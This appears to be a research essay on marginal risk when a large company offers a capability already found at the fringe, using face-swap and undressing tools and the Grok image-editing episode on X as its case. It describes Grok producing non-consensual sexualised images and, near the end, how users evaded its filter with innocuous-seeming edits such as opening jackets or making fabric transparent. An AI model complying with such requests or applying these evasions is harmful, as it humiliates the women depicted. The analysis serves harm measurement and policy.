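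In the model, an attempt must also take a novice more than two weeks. That threshold suits biological weapons, but making a fake nude takes anywhere from seconds to days, and the number of people willing to do it probably varies enormously over that range. If 1,000 people would spend a weekend making a fake of somebody they know, and 100,000 would spend two minutes on it, a tool that makes the same picture in two minutes instead of a weekend multiplies the number of people making fakes by a hundred.

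### Available and accessible

Access can be an obstacle as well as time. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that debates about releasing AI have focused on whether a system is available and neglected whether people can use it. The paper divides access into three axes.

*Resourcing* covers computing power and money. Anyone could download Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, but in early 2025 they needed at least $200,000 worth of specialised chips to run it on their own hardware. At the time, most popular models were free to use online, within limits.

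*Technical usability* covers a system's interface and the skill needed to use it. A good interface lets people without technical training do technical things, including people with bad intentions. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of apps that people have used to make non-consensual intimate imagery, including of minors. These apps put a purpose-built interface on top of an image generator, which need not itself improve.

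*Utility* is whether the system is useful to a particular person, which can depend on whether it works in their language. Better support for a language helps its speakers, including attackers, sometimes in places where few people monitor for abuse.

An incumbent can improve access on all three axes without training a better model, by paying for the computing, adding a button and translating the menus. Most of this raises t in the formula, though greater utility can also raise s. Solaiman and colleagues treat distribution as a further step, in which wider reach adds both people who benefit and people who may do harm.

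The framework is a checklist, so it cannot predict how much harm a given improvement in access would add. Some of its points also favour the incumbent, such as the control a company keeps over a model it hosts.

### Does a full risk assessment already count this?

Defenders of marginal risk can reasonably reply that marginal risk, unlike uplift, already depends on how many people act. On this view, the critics have confused the two concepts, and their criticism only points out the difference between them.

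They are right about the definition, and some published models support them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage. It distinguishes "efficacy uplift", the proportional rise in the probability of success, from "volume uplift", the proportional rise in the number of attacks. No single factor drove the increase in risk across the nine scenarios, so assessing only success rates would have missed much of it.

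*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula and adds a multiplier for how the developer releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for a service open to the public, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights. The paper also points out that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks, in its September 2025 framework, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". That wording could cover harm from an increase in the number of attackers.

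The part of the criticism that still holds is about evidence. Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts about ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from AI models simulating experts. In the ransomware scenario, where the two could be compared, the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were often lower than the humans', by up to 70 percent. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

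Anterola and colleagues likewise call all their values illustrative, and say their evidence is weakest on how release conditions change the harm. Their multiplier also depends on the kind of access, not the number of users. Two public services would both get a 1 even if one had ten thousand users and the other a billion, so the estimate of attack volume would have to account for the difference.

The terms for reach exist, but nobody has measured them well. A company that runs a careful uplift study and finds no uplift has measured only one of the five terms. It can say that its model makes individuals no more capable, but to say that the release adds no risk, it also needs to estimate how many people will try to cause harm. An incumbent is better placed than most to do this, since it presumably forecasts how many people will use a new feature before deciding to build it.

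### Determined attackers and casual ones

The argument from reach is much weaker for rare, determined attackers. Somebody who has spent a year planning to release a pathogen will look for tools, compare them and put up with a bad interface. Suppose there are 50 such people in the world, and 45 already know about an obscure model that would help. If an incumbent releases an equally capable one and all 50 hear of it, the number of attempts rises by a ninth. If a more capable model instead raised their success rate, s, from 1 to 5 percent, expected harm would rise fivefold, so s is the right term to worry about for threats like this.

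The results of Murray and colleagues support the same conclusion, though they rely on simulated experts. In their results, the volume of attacks rose most for phishing by amateurs and for data breaches by attackers one level above amateurs on a five-level scale. The AI of 2025 did not increase the volume of espionage by the most capable institutions.

Reach still matters somewhat for determined attackers because they can be badly informed, as in Williams and colleagues' case of the famous but less capable model. Murray and colleagues note that better odds of success may also tempt more people to try. If one success could kill thousands, even five more attempts are serious.

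Casual misusers, by contrast, are put off by small obstacles. Removing those obstacles therefore matters a lot, but safeguards should also work better on this group. Suppose, in the undressing example, that the company's filter stops 98 percent of the 50,000 newcomers, who then give up, but only half of the 10,000 former website users, who know some ways around it. The newcomers make 1,000 fakes. If the blocked website users go back to the website, the total is 11,000, a tenth more than before the release. If they give up, it is 6,000. With a filter that stops only half of the newcomers, the total would be 35,000 or 30,000. For a product aimed at the general public, the quality of the filter can therefore matter far more than whether a website already offers the same thing.

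## Convenience and the history of face-swap software

*Convenience* is the reduction in time, money, skill and number of steps needed to use a capability. All four are measurable, as the minutes a user waits, the price of a picture, the share of untrained people who complete the task, and the number of steps it takes, such as collecting photographs of the target.

Lower barriers should mainly raise t in the earlier formula, the share of people aware of a tool who use it to do harm. Face-swap and undressing software is a good test of this because mostly small developers lowered all four barriers between 2017 and 2025, while the main harmful use remained sexual fakes of women.

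### From hundreds of photographs to one

Reddit already had a forum for fake celebrity pornography when a user calling himself "deepfakes" found a way to automate the making of fake videos. According to The Daily Dot, he was a programmer with no expertise in machine learning, and his method used hundreds of images of a face. The security company Sophos noted that he needed only a home computer and open-source code. A forum devoted to such videos opened on 2 November 2017 and soon drew several thousand visitors, many of whom made their own, according to Anderson, an electrical engineer at Stanford. *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked* (Cole, 2017) was the first press report, published on 11 December. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) records that the forum had more than 90,000 subscribers and that Reddit banned it in February 2018.

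In mid-January 2018, members of these forums released FakeApp, a program that let people run the algorithm without handling code. It required less skill and fewer steps, though users presumably still had to collect the pictures and wait for the network to train. VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* reports that soon "it seemed like every fake porn enthusiast" was making videos, with varying success, but this was a reporter's impression rather than a count.

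DeepFaceLab, a free open-source package for skilled users, followed the same year. Its page on GitHub, a code-hosting site, directed people who needed help to MrDeepFakes, the largest site for such videos. DeepFaceLab had 17,200 GitHub stars by 2025, according to Ding and Suresh. Stars are bookmarks, so they show interest among GitHub users but not how many of them made anything with the software.

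DeepNude, released in 2019, required far less work from its users. It made a fake nude from a single photograph, so they did not have to collect images or train a model. It did not work on men because its developer had trained it only on images of women. Ding and colleagues report that it had more than 95,000 active users. It is the first of these tools with a figure for the number of users rather than the size of an audience.

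Meanwhile, ordinary people were swapping faces on their phones. According to KQED, most people who knew the term "face-swapping" knew it as an innocuous social media feature. Snapchat had a version, and the apps Zao and Reface let users put a face into short clips. *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* (Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues, 2023) describes the output of the most accessible apps as video with fixed audio, such as a song or a film line, which people made for fun and did not regard as a danger to society.

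These apps were probably the easiest face-swapping tools of their time, but they were easy to use only for the jokes their developers had planned for. Someone who wanted a sexual fake of a colleague still had to use a different tool. The apps therefore suggest that ease alone doesn't cause harm. This supports premise (4), since a company can adopt a fringe capability in a form so narrow that the harmful task stays as hard as it was.

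### What the undressing sites charge for

Diffusion models made undressing software better and cheaper to offer. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* dates the change to 2023, when an internet connection and one photograph became enough to target any woman.

Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) give the most careful description of the resulting market in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*. They collected site names from campaign groups and from "top undressing apps" articles found through Google, and stopped when further searches produced nothing new. They found 24 sites, 20 of which were still online in July 2024. Two researchers independently went through the first ten page by page, as a customer would, and agreed closely on what they saw. One of them then reviewed the rest. For ethical reasons the team uploaded no photographs, so their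 findings cover what the sites advertise, which some sites may not deliver.

Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women in pictures. Half of them said that the user should have the consent of the person in the picture, but only seven said so outside their terms of service. Half of the 20 sites offered to put the person into a sexual scene.

The cheapest paid plans on the 19 automated sites averaged $0.31 a picture and ranged from $0.06 to $1.00. The remaining site charged $20 to have a human "expert" work on the photograph with AI tools. That is about 65 times the automated average, though the comparison relies on a single site. Eight sites would undress a photograph for free, but blurred or watermarked the result until the customer paid.

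The sites also required little effort from users. Ten let visitors browse without an account until they tried to buy or generate something, and four never required a login to start generating. Twelve let users sign in with a Google account instead of filling in a form.

Several operators charged extra for convenience. Eight sites sold faster generation, and ten sold a better place in the queue. Presumably some customers pay, which would mean that even a short wait deters people. Exact waiting times are harder to find, although Ding and Suresh cite a 2022 newspaper article whose headline gave eight seconds for one image.

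Usage figures are incomplete. Indicator reports that the main address of Clothoff, one of the best-known sites, had 1.98 million visits in October 2025. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, Gibson's team note that one site claims over 100,000 daily users, though its operator has an obvious reason to exaggerate. Neither figure measures how many pictures people made, or how many of the people in them had agreed.

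### How much skill still matters

Evidence from people who make or want these fakes suggests that skill matters less than it used to but still matters, even if one photograph and 31 cents are enough to make one.

Mehta and colleagues tested the effect of skill directly, using the tools of a few years ago. They recruited university students who had taken at least an introductory course in computing or visual effects, and gave them two hours to make a video of a member of the research team speaking a scripted sentence. When the students had to find their own tools, 9 of 39 succeeded. In a second session, the researchers supplied two programs with tutorials, and 17 of the 29 students who returned succeeded. By then the students had some practice, and the ten who did not return may have been the least able or the least keen, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to the supplied tools.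 Reviewers recognised all the videos as fakes.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was finding the right tool, followed by getting it to work. The students' requests for help suggest that the second problem was bigger, since half were about debugging and only about one in seven were about choosing a tool. A company that puts a working button in an app removes both obstacles. One volunteer left the study early for fear of downloading malicious software, and a famous app may remove that obstacle too, because people have much less reason to worry about it than about a fringe tool.

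Cui and colleagues provide more recent evidence from a 4chan board, where they downloaded 80,366 posts from 27 January to 8 March 2026. They used image classifiers to find sexual fakes, a language model to identify requests, and face recognition to check whether a fake of the requested person appeared in the same thread. They found a match for 22.6 percent of the 16,876 requests. The true rate is probably higher, because face recognition misses unclear faces.

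Sixty-one named accounts posted 4,981 fakes, about a fifth of the total, and the busiest posted 780. About nine in ten posts on the board are anonymous, so nobody knows whether the other four fifths of the fakes came from a few dozen people or from thousands. Seventeen of the named accounts also gave technical advice. One guide that circulated on the board explained how to cut the time to generate a video on a home computer from 50 minutes to 5.

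*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap between demand and supply on a different 4chan board in the second half of 2025, where only 62 of 17,702 requests for fakes (0.4 percent) were answered. This rate isn't comparable with the one from Cui and colleagues, who searched the whole thread for a matching face, because Medeiros and colleagues counted only direct replies and used only text. Medeiros and colleagues also followed 71 named users who started in other roles and later posted their own fakes. Of these, 40 had earlier been in contact with someone who taught the techniques. That fits the idea that teaching creates new producers, but without the same figure for users who never became producers, it can't show that the teaching made the difference.

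People post a photograph and wait, with perhaps a one in four chance of an answer, even though a website would make the image for less than a dollar. Some may distrust the sites or have no easy way to pay, since five of the 20 in the audit took only cryptocurrency. Others may want better results. On the board that Medeiros and colleagues studied, 30 percent of reactions to links to paid sites were negative, while almost 90 percent of reactions to files for customising a model were positive. Some also want an audience, which a private tool doesn't provide. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that a common motive for requesting such images was to humiliate the woman in public, and that control and power were more fundamental motives than sexual gratification.

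People also still pay for skill. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 offers of AI-made sexual content on the freelance site Fiverr, and 82.8 percent of them included features that make deepfakes possible. Three quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025, well after the one-click sites appeared. So cheap automated sites have not driven out the specialists, who may offer quality that the sites can't match.

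The unanswered requests are the closest available proxy for the number of people who want a fake and don't have one. Cui and colleagues counted about 13,000 in 41 days. That count overstates serious demand because requests are free and one person can post many, and some of those people will have gone on to a paid site. Still, it suggests that the effort of making a fake was holding many people back in 2026.

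### The same defence at the fringe

Developers of fringe tools were using the "already out there" argument years before Musk shared his post about the other apps. *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with eleven men who developed, supported, moderated or used an open-source deepfake project. The project's leaders publicly opposed non-consensual pornography and banned people who asked for help making it. They also helped recruit the interviewees, so the sample is friendly and self-selected, but it is good enough to show which arguments were circulating.

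Many of them thought further development was inevitable because the original algorithm had spread so widely, and that stopping their own work would only delay it. "This genie's out of the bottle," one said. Another listed rival programs that people could use if the project closed. Discussing a probable attempt to influence an election with the software, a leader said the people responsible would otherwise have used another app. Others asked whether anyone would blame Photoshop.

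The argument is stronger for these volunteers than for an incumbent. Their project was one of several similar ones, all free and fairly hard to use. Anyone who could run one could probably find and run another, so closing theirs might have changed little. An incumbent cannot make the same argument, because most of its users have never looked for such a program.

Some interviewees also relied on an opposing argument, that difficulty prevents some abuse. One suspected that the leaders kept the software difficult "on purpose to weed out" people with bad intentions and little technical knowledge. Another observed that those who want abusive pornography "just want the end result", and thought that restrictions in the code would stop many of them, even though good programmers could remove the restrictions. The leaders' policy of refusing technical help makes sense only if they assumed the same.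 Yet one of the leaders also wanted to make the field "as accessible as possible". If difficulty protects people, making the software easier to use removes some of that protection, even when the capability has been public for years.

### Did easier tools lead to more use?

Use of face-swap software rose each time the software became easier to use, but image quality and press attention were changing too, so ease alone may not explain the growth. Which of the three mattered most bears directly on premise (3). If people came for better images, a large company that only matches the quality of fringe tools should attract few new misusers. It could attract many if people came because the tools were easy to use or well known, since a large company's launch would make the capability both.

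| Tool | Photographs needed | Price | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit code, 2017 | Hundreds | Free | Over 90,000 forum subscribers |
| FakeApp, 2018 | Probably hundreds | — | Anecdote |
| DeepFaceLab, 2018 | Many | Free | 17,200 GitHub stars |
| DeepNude, 2019 | One | — | Over 95,000 active users |
| Phone apps | — | Often free | 3 of 39 students had tried making joke fakes |
| Undressing sites, 2023–25 | One | $0.31 on average | 1.98 million visits to one site in a month |

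The data in this column can't show a trend. Only DeepNude and the undressing sites have anything close to usage data, and those are single figures with no earlier figures for comparison. The evidence for FakeApp is anecdotal. The other rows cover the size of an audience, a number of bookmarks and the habits of a few students.

The timing doesn't show which explanation is right either. Cole's article appeared about five weeks before FakeApp, so press coverage could have contributed as much as the program to the forum's growth that winter. Sophos relayed a report that production had "exploded" and that thousands of people were taking part, but the same report described the results as increasingly hard to spot, so quality was rising too. Press attention is also a serious alternative explanation for DeepNude's popularity, because Medeiros and colleagues note that technical forums became much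 busier after journalists covered it. Realism is a less likely explanation, because viewers could often tell that DeepNude's pictures were fake. After 2023, ease of use, price and quality improved together.

The best evidence that effort matters comes from comparisons within the 4chan data, where the press coverage and the community were the same. A common way to make still images of a particular person is to adapt a model to their face, which takes about 20 good photographs. The usual way to make a video is to animate one photograph. Private people make up 60.3 percent of the targets in videos and 53.5 percent in images, as we would expect if needing more photographs is an obstacle. The gap is modest, some of the still images also needed only one photograph, and the software that distinguished celebrities from private people was right about 88 percent of the time. But better image quality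 or more publicity would not obviously produce this pattern. It is evidence that effort affects who becomes a target, but not that each fall in effort increased the total number of fakes.

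## Distribution and Grok's undressing of photographs on X

Most of the tools in that history came from small developers. People had to look for them, and whatever they made stayed on their own computers until they posted it somewhere. A large company can change both without improving the software.

*Distribution* means both how many people a capability reaches by default and how many people see its output. One can be large while the other is small. A face-swap button in a popular messaging app reaches hundreds of millions of people, even if each sends the result to only one friend. Obscure software has few users, but if a famous account reposts one of their videos, millions may see it.

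In the formula P × k × t × s × h, a tool's reach mainly raises k, the share of people who know of a suitable tool. The audience for the output mainly raises h, because a fake nude presumably does more damage once the victim's colleagues have seen it. Public output can also raise k and t, since everyone who sees a fake learns that the tool exists and that other people use it. Suppose that 10,000 people each decide unprompted to make one fake. If the results stay private, the total is 10,000. If each public fake leads on average to half another one, the total is 10,000 + 5,000 + 2,500 and so on, which comes to 20,000. At nine-tenths of another one, it comes to 100,000. (These figures are invented.)

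### Large companies as carriers of small tools

A large company can distribute an undressing tool without building one. In *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* (January 2026), the Tech Transparency Project counted 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress a woman in a photograph or put her in a bikini. Because 38 were in both stores, there were 64 different apps. The analytics firm AppMagic put their combined downloads at 705 million and their revenue at $117 million, of which Apple and Google take up to 30 percent.

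The testers searched both stores for "nudify" and "undress", tried dozens of the top results, and added dozens more apps from a list shared by the broadcaster CNBC. They uploaded AI-made pictures of women who do not exist and used only free features. A few apps had no free features, so the testers could see only the templates those apps offered.

The 705 million downloads measure how many times people installed software that can undress someone in a picture, not how many people wanted to use it that way. Many of the apps are general video generators, face-swappers or dress-up games. DreamFace, which has more than 10 million downloads, offers talking avatars and lip-sync animations, but it also turned a picture of a woman in a sweater into a video of her dancing topless. Most of its users probably never tried anything like this, and many may not know that it is possible.

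Apple and Google can reduce that reach quickly when they choose to. Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps, and Google took down 31. ISD, which researches online harm, still found undressing apps in both companies' app stores using common search terms in March 2026, but not in June.

Large companies also distribute small tools by running advertisements for them. Indicator had found more than 25,000 advertisements for undressing tools on Meta's platforms by late 2025, including at least 9,156 that ran after 10 September. A later audit, Indicator's *Meta ran more than 25,000 ads for AI nudifiers in 2025*, found at least 4,431 that appeared since 4 December. The number of advertisements is a poor guide to how many people saw them, because one may reach a hundred people and another a million. The advertisements in the later audit mostly promoted small services with tens of thousands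 of visits a month, and some led to scams that never delivered a picture.

The biggest undressing sites seem to depend less on social media advertising. According to ISD, the ten busiest had 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026. About 52 percent came directly, from people who typed the address or had saved it, and 25 percent came through unpaid search results. Another 16 percent came from links on other websites, 3.6 percent from social media and 2.7 percent from display advertising. These shares probably understate advertising somewhat, because a person who sees an advertisement and types the address a week later counts as a direct visitor. Even so, search engines appear to matter more than Meta for the sites that already dominate the market.

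Heavy promotion can also fail. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, Patane's report for the research company Graphika, describes a network of about 45,000 probably automated accounts on X that promoted one undressing service more than 74,000 times in eleven months. The posts Patane examined most closely got little or no response.

In all these cases, the large company helps people find a tool, but the user receives the picture in private. With Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI built into X, the tool and the audience were on the same platform.

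### From four steps to one reply

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, divides the older way of making a sexual fake into four steps. The maker had to find a capable tool, obtain and upload a photograph of the target, generate the fake in private, and publish it somewhere else. On X, a user only had to reply to a woman's photograph, tag Grok and type an instruction. Grok took the picture from the conversation, edited it and posted the result underneath, where she and anyone else reading could see it.

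Of the steps that disappeared, the decision to publish may have mattered most. Finding a tool had become fairly easy by 2025, and many people had pictures of the person they wanted to target. But somebody who makes a fake on a website has to decide to show it to other people, and some never do. On X, publication was automatic, which increases the number of public fakes even if the total number of fakes stays the same. This makes comparisons with private tools difficult.

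From about 20 December 2025, a growing number of users got Grok to produce pictures of scantily clad people, according to the timeline in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). On 24 December, Musk announced that users could edit images on X with Grok, and the feature worked without the original poster's permission or knowledge. Requests to undress women rose sharply between 28 and 31 December. On the 31st, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. He responded to the undressing trend with a laughing emoji on 2 January, and a day later warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

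Public replies can lead to more requests. In one case, a 23-year-old student had posted a photograph of herself and her boyfriend in a bar. The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* recounts that one stranger asked Grok to remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and another then asked it to replace the bikini with dental floss. The second man already had the tool, the picture and the idea in front of him. ISD also describes threads in which the requests grew steadily more vulgar.

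### How many images Grok posted

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, counted Grok's public images using data from a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts of 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the next nine days, about fourteen times as many.

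To estimate how many were sexual, the reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model picked out the images of women, and the other judged whether those images were sexual. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 percent of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women, an estimate they called conservative.

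The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used a broader definition and got a larger number. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok had posted over eleven days and classified them with the help of AI, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). It judged 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, to be sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* puts the estimated total across all 4.6 million images at 3,002,712.

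The last few digits are not meaningful, but a random sample of this size estimates the share to within about 0.7 percentage points. CCDH's estimate for children is much less precise because it is based on only 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children. CCDH scaled these up to about 23,000, but sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

CCDH's definition of a sexualised image is a bigger worry than its sampling. It counted any image that showed somebody in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or covered in sexually suggestive fluid. Musk's own bikini picture would presumably count. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* points out that CCDH also did not look at what users had asked for, so its figure may include pictures that were already sexual before Grok edited them. For example, the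 total could include a holiday photograph of somebody in swimwear where the user only asked Grok to brighten the sky.

Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, analysed the images Grok posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and counted about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed somebody. The detection company Copyleaks reported a far lower rate, about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the images it observed on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok's mass undressing event isn't an aberration. It's the new normal*.

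| Who counted | When | What they counted | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 200,000 |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 273,000 |
| Oh | 5 to 6 January | Suggestive or undressing images | 161,000 |
| Copyleaks | 31 December | Non-consensual sexualised images in the stream it observed | 1,440 |

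The daily averages are simple conversions of the published figures. Three of the four are within a factor of two of each other, which is decent agreement given the different methods, definitions and dates. Copyleaks looked at the first day of the surge and probably saw only part of the stream, so its figure does not contradict the others.

Estimates of the sexual share of Grok's output vary more widely. Oh put it at 85 percent and CCDH at 65 percent. Conger and colleagues, who counted only images of women, estimated at least 41 percent. If Oh's share applied on the day of her hourly count, Grok would have posted about 190,000 images of all kinds that day, but the New York Times data give a daily average of about 490,000. Oh may have missed many harmless images or measured the share over a different period.

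### Did Grok produce more than the undressing sites?

Oh's most quoted comparison is between Grok and other websites. The Star reports that "the other top five websites for such content" averaged 79 new undressing images an hour, while Grok posted 6,700. TechSpot took 79 to be the total for the other sites, which would make Grok's output about 85 times theirs. If 79 was the average for each site, the five together produced 395 an hour, and Grok's output was about 17 times theirs.

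Either way, the count cannot include images people made in private, and most undressing sites give the picture to the customer without publishing it. Site visits give a rough idea of how many images might be missing. ISD's figure for the ten busiest sites is 161 million visits in three months, or about 16 million in nine days. If one visit in nine produced a sexual fake, those sites made about as many as the 1.8 million sexualised images of women that Grok posted over the same length of time.

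ISD's list includes face-swappers and general image editors, so many visitors must have had other purposes. Indicator tracked a different group of ten leading sites, which had a little over 10 million visits in October 2025, or about 3 million in nine days. To match Grok, those sites would have needed roughly six fakes for every ten visits, which is also possible because one customer can make several pictures. The published figures therefore don't show that Grok *made* more fakes than the undressing sites did. Musk may well be right if his point about the "millions" of other apps was that people were already making such pictures in enormous numbers.

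There is better evidence that Grok *published* far more. Conger and colleagues compare it with Mr. Deepfakes, which hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The comparison is imperfect, since a pornographic video takes more work to make than a bikini picture and is more explicit. But the site took years to accumulate its collection, and by any of the three larger estimates, Grok posted more than three times that many pictures in a single day.

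Comparing Grok's output before and after Musk's posts avoids most of these problems. Even if all 311,762 images from the nine days before the posts were sexualised images of women, which is surely false, Grok produced nearly six times as many such images in the next nine days, an increase of about 1.5 million. The increase would disappear only if such images made up about 7 percent of the later total, far below any of the estimates.

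Some of the 1.5 million pictures were consensual. Indicator reported that by the second week of January, adult performers who asked Grok to undress their own pictures appeared to account for a sizable part of what was visible. Nobody measured their share, but even if it was half, which seems unlikely for the period as a whole, the number of non-consensual pictures still rose by hundreds of thousands.

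### What caused the jump?

Musk's promotion, a new editing feature and a wave of press coverage all came within about two weeks of each other, so distribution may not explain the whole increase.

The dates suggest that the editing feature alone did not cause the rise in images. Musk announced it on 24 December, so it existed for seven of the nine days in which Grok posted only 311,762 images. Some users may have received the feature late, and Musk's bikini picture did not start the undressing trend, which was already growing by the 28th. Still, most of the rise came when Grok could already edit photographs. Capability alone does not easily explain this timing, but it would make sense if many people had not known about the feature or had not thought of using it this way.

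Press coverage is harder to separate from Musk's promotion. ISD counted 3,307 news posts about synthetic intimate imagery in December and 18,510 in January. Most of this coverage must have been a response to the number of pictures, but readers of every article also learned what Grok would do. The distinction between coverage and promotion matters less for premise (3) than one might expect, because both came with the company's size. The owner of a small undressing site can't start a worldwide trend with a joke about himself, and few newspapers would report on the site if he tried.

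Weak safeguards were also necessary. ChatGPT also had an enormous audience and could edit photographs, but The Star reports that it refused to put real people into sexualised clothing when tested in January. Indicator cites a Wired investigation that found people had still got non-consensual sexualised images out of both OpenAI's and Google's chatbots. But Grok imposed far fewer limits, so in the formula's terms it combined a very high k with an s close to 1.

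Much of what Grok produced was less explicit than the output of a cheap undressing site, which is the most awkward fact for the critics. Many of the pictures showed bikinis or underwear. Each picture may therefore have done less harm because it was less explicit, but more harm because strangers, friends and the woman herself could all see it. The student with the dental-floss picture said she felt "hopeless, helpless and just disgusted". An influencer told the same reporters that other websites had finally begun to take down fakes of her when Grok started producing a flood of new ones.

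### After the paywall

On 8 January X restricted Grok's image creation on the platform to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly, according to Conger and colleagues. The model was as capable as before, and Harrison Dupré notes that it would still undress people for anyone who paid. The drop is some of the best evidence in the episode that a small obstacle deters casual misuse. The restriction also partly supports premise (4), because it shows that an incumbent can cut off most of its users in a day, which no one can do with software that people run at home.

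But the paywall doesn't show how much price alone reduced public images, because paying also makes users easier to identify, several governments were threatening action, and the novelty was wearing off. Grok's separate website also continued to generate sexual images for free, including very graphic ones, so some users may have moved there. A fall in public images benefits the people they would have publicly humiliated, but it doesn't show that fewer fakes were made.

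X went further on 14 January, saying it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new limits did not cover the Grok app or website.

ISD searched X for requests to change a woman's clothes or appearance and found more than 428,000 between November and the end of March. Most were from late December to 11 January, but people kept asking, with over 33,000 requests in February and 15,000 in March. The search must have missed many requests, since the total is far below the number of images Grok posted, but it gives a fair idea of the trend.

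Fontana and colleagues found that Grok was still producing what these users wanted. ISD, which looked less systematically at nearly the same weeks, thought that Grok "appears to have stopped". Between 19 February and 27 March, Fontana and colleagues used ten accounts they controlled to check Grok's public replies at random times, collecting about 2 million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, and the researchers could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041.

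An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexual image of a real person and Grok seemed to have complied. One of the researchers reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the image conversations. In 57 of the confirmed cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding these lowers the share to 2.94 percent. The team used a single reviewer to spare others from the material, so that person's judgement of what counts as intimate affects the result.

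The 65 percent and 3 percent figures for the sexual share of Grok's images are not comparable, so they do not show how much the restrictions reduced it. CCDH judged the picture alone, whereas Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request and an output that matched it. Fontana and colleagues also have no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether the problem grew or shrank. Taken together with the drop in requests, the two figures suggest that a large fall in public images seems very likely, but its size is unknown. The sample contains about 41 confirmed cases a day, and the number across X must have been higher.

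The confirmed cases also suggest how people got around the filter. Only 5.2 percent involved a change into swimwear, the kind of edit that X had singled out. Users instead got Grok to open buttons, make fabric transparent, change a pose or copy a costume from a second picture. Many of these requests look harmless out of context. For example, "open the jacket" is an ordinary request for a clothing advertisement, so a filter that checks each instruction separately will tend to let it through.

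A few users were responsible for many of the cases. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users, but 170 repeat users accounted for 56 percent of them, and the nine most active for 20 percent. Suspending those nine accounts would have removed a fifth of the cases, unless their owners came back under new names. The January counts cover images rather than users, so nobody can tell whether the paywall had left mostly a few frequent misusers where there had been many occasional ones. Such a shift would fit the idea that casual misusers leave first.

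### Grok in late 2026

Evidence about Grok's later behaviour is thinner. Wired reported in June 2026 that sexualised fakes of famous women were still on Grok's platform, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). This does not prove that Grok was still generating new ones, since old pictures can stay online; ISD had found in March that pictures from December were still up. However, Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* that users could still make such pictures of almost anyone.

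The developer, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, gave a different account in November, when Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies. It said that it had tightened Grok's protections and that they were meant to reject every request for explicit pictures of minors or real people (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). It also said that it adjusts them "as abusers change tactics" (AsiaOne, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI*).

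Those statements describe what the protections are for, not how often they work. The Delft sample appears to be the latest systematic count, but it ends in March and covers only public replies. Grok may now refuse nearly all such requests, or it may refuse them in public and grant some in the app. An outside researcher could test this with pictures of invented people, as the Tech Transparency Project did with the app stores.

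### Did the undressing sites lose visitors?

If Grok had drawn people away from undressing sites, some of its output would have replaced fakes that those people would have made anyway. The "already out there" defence partly depends on this substitution. A fall in visits to the sites in early January would be a sign of it.

The published traffic figures are not good enough to show whether visits to undressing sites rose or fell during the Grok episode. ISD counted 161 million visits to ten sites from December to February, or about 54 million a month, while Indicator recorded about 10 million to its own ten sites in October. The fivefold difference is not good evidence of a rise, because the lists differ and ISD's includes general editing tools. An earlier ISD study, which used yet another list, found 21 million visits a month to 31 sites, according to 404 Media. The 161 million is also a single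 total for three months, so it could hide a dip in January.

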